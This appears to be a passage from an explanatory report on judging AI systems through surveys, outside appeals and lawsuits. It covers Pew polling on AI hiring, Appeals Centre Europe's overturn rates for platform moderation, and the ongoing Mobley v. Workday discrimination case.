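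Large platforms usually build their own moderation systems, so no customer has a second copy of the evidence. BSR saw what Meta chose to share. Meta could have refused to provide the sample of posts left up that an independent estimate of recall requires.

The NHS was in a stronger position with Babylon because it was paying for the service. Other public bodies that buy AI systems could require in the contract that evaluators get access, including to the data needed to judge safety and cost.

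## What surveys, appeals and lawsuits show about the people affected

Applicants, patients and platform users can answer surveys, appeal and sue, though they can't demand data through a contract as a public body can. Surveys, appeals and lawsuits bring in criteria that operators tend to leave out, but they also give a skewed picture, because the people who complain are rarely typical of everyone affected.

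### What people say they want

People care about a system's results, such as whether they got the job, saw a doctor in time or kept their post. They also care about how it treated them, including whether they got a reason, could reach a human and could object. Surveys are better evidence about treatment than about results, since a rejected applicant rarely knows whether the rejection was right.

In December 2022, the Pew Research Center asked about 11,000 US adults whether they would want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions, and 66% said no. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* loosely reports this as two-thirds of Americans not wanting to apply for a job via AI. Answers varied widely with the role each question gave the AI. While 71% opposed letting it make the final hiring decision, only 41% opposed letting it review applications. A campaigner could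 quote the 71% and a vendor the 41%, but reviewing applications is closer to what most screening software does.

In the same survey, 47% thought AI would be better than people at treating all applicants the same way and 15% thought it would be worse, so dislike of AI hiring isn't simply a fear of bias. People may also accept AI hiring more readily in practice than in surveys. In the Philippine experiment, most applicants who chose an interviewer picked the AI, although it could interview them immediately and a recruiter often couldn't.

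The job seekers interviewed at the Danish recruitment agency wanted a decent rejection with reasons, but a wrong reason is of little use. Jill Hughes, one of the people suing the software company Workday, said some employers rejected her for not meeting minimum requirements that she did meet. An employer that measured only how many rejected applicants received a reason would count her rejections as successes.

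In healthcare, 60% of Americans told Pew in the same month that they would be uncomfortable if their own provider relied on AI for things like diagnosing disease and recommending treatment. In a survey of roughly 2,000 US adults, published in 2024, Jodyn Platt, Paige Nong and colleagues found that more than six in ten said it was "very true" that being notified about the use of AI in their care was important to them.

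Neither question was about emergency triage, where a patient may want to know about the AI but care far more about seeing a doctor in time. A hospital could satisfy the wish for notice with a poster in the waiting room and still not know how often triage misses heart attacks, so it needs to measure both notice and missed cases.

The clearest evidence on removed posts comes from a 2019 study by Shagun Jhaver and colleagues, in which 907 Reddit users described how they felt about losing a post. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% didn't understand why it had happened. Users who received an explanation were more likely to think the removal fair, which is a good reason to give explanations. But a platform could also improve its fairness ratings by explaining its mistakes better without making fewer of them, so these ratings can't replace a check on whether the removals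 were right.

### Appeals to an outside body

An appeal is more specific than a survey answer because it concerns a single decision that someone else can examine. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users take disputes with a platform to certified outside bodies. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Users can submit a dispute for free. The centre checks that the dispute is within its scope and asks the platform for the content. Its reviewers then decide whether the platform followed its own rules, including any exceptions based on human rights. The platform doesn't have to obey the decision, but it must engage with the process in good faith.

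Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). About 12,400 were eligible. The table gives results for the three main kinds of dispute.

| What the user wanted | Eligible disputes | Decided after seeing the content | Platform overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their account back | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
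| Their post back | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Someone else's post taken down | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

Overall, the centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases in which it saw the content. If a platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default without seeing it, and it did so in 7,378 of its 10,285 decisions. Counting those defaults, users won 88% of all decisions, but a reviewer looked at the content and found the platform wrong in only 17%.

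The 59% is the most useful of these figures, though it isn't an error rate for the platforms. The default decisions are evidence that platforms failed to cooperate, not that they moderated badly. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) reported that more than three-quarters of its early decisions had overturned the platform. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act* points out that this share included cases in which the platform sent nothing, so comparing it with the later 59% would wrongly suggest that moderation had improved.

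There were nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. The number rose because the centre had begun to accept disputes about Instagram and suspended accounts, and more organisations had learned to use it, not because moderation had become nine times worse.

eucrim, a European law journal, reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems and that about 30% of those appeals succeeded. In the same period, the EU's outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. Someone who goes to the trouble of finding an outside body probably has a better case than someone who taps "appeal" on a phone, so the higher rate doesn't mean that the outside bodies are stricter.

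The centre's independence is also open to question, because it started with a grant from the trust that runs the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded. However, its results show little sign of favouritism towards Meta. It overruled Instagram in 71% of cases about posts left up, compared with 63% for TikTok and 53% for YouTube, although the rate for Facebook was only 55%.

### Who appeals and who doesn't

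Three campaign organisations, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,160 cases in which the centre reviewed a post that a platform had left up. All three look for hate speech, and they won 68% of their cases. If they brought exactly 1,000, everyone else won about 58%. The 63% in the table therefore depends a good deal on who complained. It would have been higher if the campaigners had submitted only their clearest examples, even though the platforms would have been no worse.

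The complaints are still useful. The Slovak group, digiQ, mostly submitted hate speech in Slovak that platforms' software had missed or that platforms had apparently never assessed, and the centre agreed with it in 84% of cases. The rate of successful appeals can't show how much Slovak hate speech stays up, but 84% is a strong reason for a platform to find out by drawing a random sample of Slovak posts.

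Many people never appeal. Some don't know that they can, and Appeals Centre Europe complains that platforms do too little to tell users about bodies like it. The Centre's forms are available in only seven languages, so a Maltese or Slovak speaker has to fill one out in a foreign language. Others may decide that a lost post isn't worth the average wait of 65 days. People who leave a platform because of abuse have even less reason to return to file a dispute.

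Appeals also record wrongful removals differently from abuse that stays up. When a platform removes a post, the person who posted it can contest the decision. When abuse stays up, there may be no decision to contest until someone reports the post. One racist comment can hurt thousands of people and produce one dispute or none, whereas a thousand wrongly removed holiday photos could produce a thousand disputes. An error rate based on reinstated posts, like the one TikTok used, leaves out the targets of abuse.

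The targets have one advantage at the centre, because its reviewers can often follow a link to a post that is still online and so depend less on the platform to supply it. Reviewers decided about a third of these cases by default, compared with two-thirds of cases about removed posts and almost all cases about accounts. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. So people who had lost an entire account, with their contacts, photos and perhaps income, were the least likely to get a real review.

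Even when the centre rules against a platform, the platform often does nothing. In the three organisations' disputes, the centre knows of only a handful of cases in which platforms acted on its decisions. In March 2026 another group, Vigilia Tech, submitted hundreds of disputes over racist Instagram posts about a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. By the time of its report, the centre had reviewed 20 of them and ruled against Meta in every one, but several of the posts were still up.

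The centre doesn't publish the share of its decisions that platforms carried out, because platforms don't consistently report whether they did so. That share would matter more to a complainant than the overturn rate. Individual cases may still influence evaluation indirectly, since the European Commission and national regulators asked the centre for input to a report on the platforms' systemic risks.

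### When successful appeals change nothing

Complaints about an automated system can fail to reach the people who maintain it, as the Oversight Board found in its 2022 decision on a cartoon about police violence in Colombia. Meta had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank of prohibited images that its software uses to remove matching posts automatically. When the software removed copies of the cartoon, 215 people appealed, and 98% of them won.

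Meta should have realized from those appeals that the cartoon didn't belong in the bank. It left the cartoon there until the case reached the Board, which meant its software could keep removing new copies. Meta then restored the post at issue and took the cartoon out of the bank. The Board recommended that Meta recheck any banked content that attracts many successful appeals and publish error rates for the banks.

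Nearly everyone who appealed got their post back, so Meta did very well by the usual measure of redress. But people whose copies of the post were removed and who didn't appeal got nothing. Counting how often appeals lead to a correction in the system itself would have exposed the problem much sooner. The same measure would suit a hospital, where a nurse may correct a patient's urgency rating without anyone checking whether the tool makes the same mistake with similar patients.

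### The case against Workday

Rejected job applicants have no equivalent of Appeals Centre Europe, and in New York even most calls to the city's information line went to the wrong place. The most important challenge to AI hiring has instead come through the courts.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software and was rejected every time. Some rejections came within hours, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). His CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have indicated his race to the software.

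A hundred rejections are distressing, but by themselves they are weak evidence of bias. The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who put the system's volume in 2024 at more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Even if every employer were fair, someone with a 3% chance of an offer on each application would have about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of being rejected 100 times in a row. Many people apply that often, so thousands of them would have the same experience as Mobley.

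The legal claim therefore concerns groups. Under US law, a practice has a "disparate impact" if it looks neutral but harms a protected group disproportionately. A plaintiff must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the disparity, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). A New York bias audit covers only the first requirement, and only for sex and race.

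### What the court has decided

Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but allowed Mobley's disparate impact claims based on race, age and disability to proceed.

On 16 May 2025, she preliminarily certified a "collective" for the age claim, which allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to learn of the case and opt in. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard for preliminary certification a "low bar". The court had to decide only whether the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged a common policy, not whether the allegation was true.

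Workday argued that it doesn't recommend applicants to anyone, so the collective had no members. Lin pointed out that Workday's website advertised AI-driven "job recommendations". Workday had also stated that one of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with a job posting and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low.

She also held that the common question, whether the system disadvantages people over 40, doesn't depend on how much weight each employer gives its output. Under New York's law, by contrast, whether a tool needs an audit can depend on that weight.

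In March 2026 Lin ruled that the federal law against age discrimination covers job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reports. She dismissed some of the other claims but let the plaintiffs amend them. Her decision on the amended complaint followed on 22 June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, describe three main results:

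- The claims under California law survived, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. It can be directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, even if the applicant lives in another state.
- Hughes's disability claim survived. She alleges that hiring software can pick up signs of illness, such as medical leave, and screen people out because of them.
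- A new claim of discrimination against Asian American applicants failed, because the plaintiff had never asked permission to add it. The judge didn't decide whether it was true.

In the latest ruling, reported on 6 July, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her decision on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The plaintiffs asked the court in September to certify a class action alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday opposed this on 10 November and moved to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, so ITPro's statement that a judge had approved a class action was premature. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate against anyone.

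### Workday's defence

Workday says its software looks only at qualifications and that its customers make the decisions. In the November filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it also argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. Two companies built the three tools in dispute, and each employer chooses whether to switch them on. Of the employers mentioned in the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 had enabled at least one of the tools and nearly 500 had enabled none.

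An applicant the software never scored can't have been rejected because of its score, and nobody can tell from a rejection email whether the software scored them.

Workday next argues that the plaintiffs report the same outcome, rejection or silence, from employers with and without the tools. This argument is weaker because most applications fail at both kinds of employer. Suppose an older applicant has a 4% chance of an offer at an ordinary employer, and a biased tool cuts it to 2%. If she applies to 50 employers of each kind, she can expect two offers from those without the tool and one from those with it. She would remember almost nothing but rejections from both, even though the tool had halved her chances. A useful comparison would need offer rates for many applicants, adjusted for their qualifications and the jobs they applied for.

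### What the lawsuit can and can't uncover

Unlike New York's audits, the lawsuit has made age a criterion for judging hiring software, but it has not yet produced figures on age. According to Workday, the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert didn't analyse age. The people who joined the collective can give their ages, but a comparison also requires the results of younger applicants. The plaintiffs might be able to estimate ages roughly from graduation years on CVs if they could get enough of the applications.

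Discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence, can reveal information that a published audit leaves out. In this case, it has shown how Candidate Skills Match labels people and which employers switched the tools on. Workday must also hand over the reports it files with the federal government on the make-up of its workforce, because it uses the same tools on its own applicants.

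But the court has denied the plaintiffs the most valuable evidence. In May 2025 they asked for the group membership of the people in the data Workday used to evaluate bias. Workday replied that "no such data exists", and the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025). Workday may have estimated group membership or used other data for its tests.

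A year later, the court ruled that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data under attorney-client privilege, because its lawyers had selected the data in order to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, add that Workday had not given up this protection by advertising that it tests for bias. The public can therefore read that Workday tests its products rigorously but can't see the results. (A summary on PYMNTS states that Workday did have to produce the historical data behind its tests, which is hard to reconcile with their account.)

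Maatman and colleagues, whose firm defends employers, recommend that companies put lawyers in charge of bias testing to keep the results confidential. This is sensible legal advice but bad for evaluation. New York's requirement to publish the ratios is better in that respect, despite its gaps.

The plaintiffs also failed to get applicants' records from Workday. The court held that Workday didn't control the records because, under its contract, each customer owns its own data (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Some of the employers that received subpoenas had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. The judge encouraged the parties to work this out, but until they do, the records needed to compare applicants are divided among hundreds of companies.

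A lawsuit's thoroughness also depends on the people who bring it. In January 2026 Lin questioned whether the plaintiffs' lawyers could represent a class, saying the evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel".

The court can decide whether the tools unlawfully disadvantage protected groups, but not the broader question most applicants would ask, which is whether the tools are good at recognising talent. Software could be found unlawful for putting older applicants at an unjustified disadvantage even if it selected excellent recruits, while software that overlooked capable people could be found lawful if it did so equally often across age and race. If the parties settle, there may be no finding, and the 15,000 people who joined may never learn whether the software scored them.
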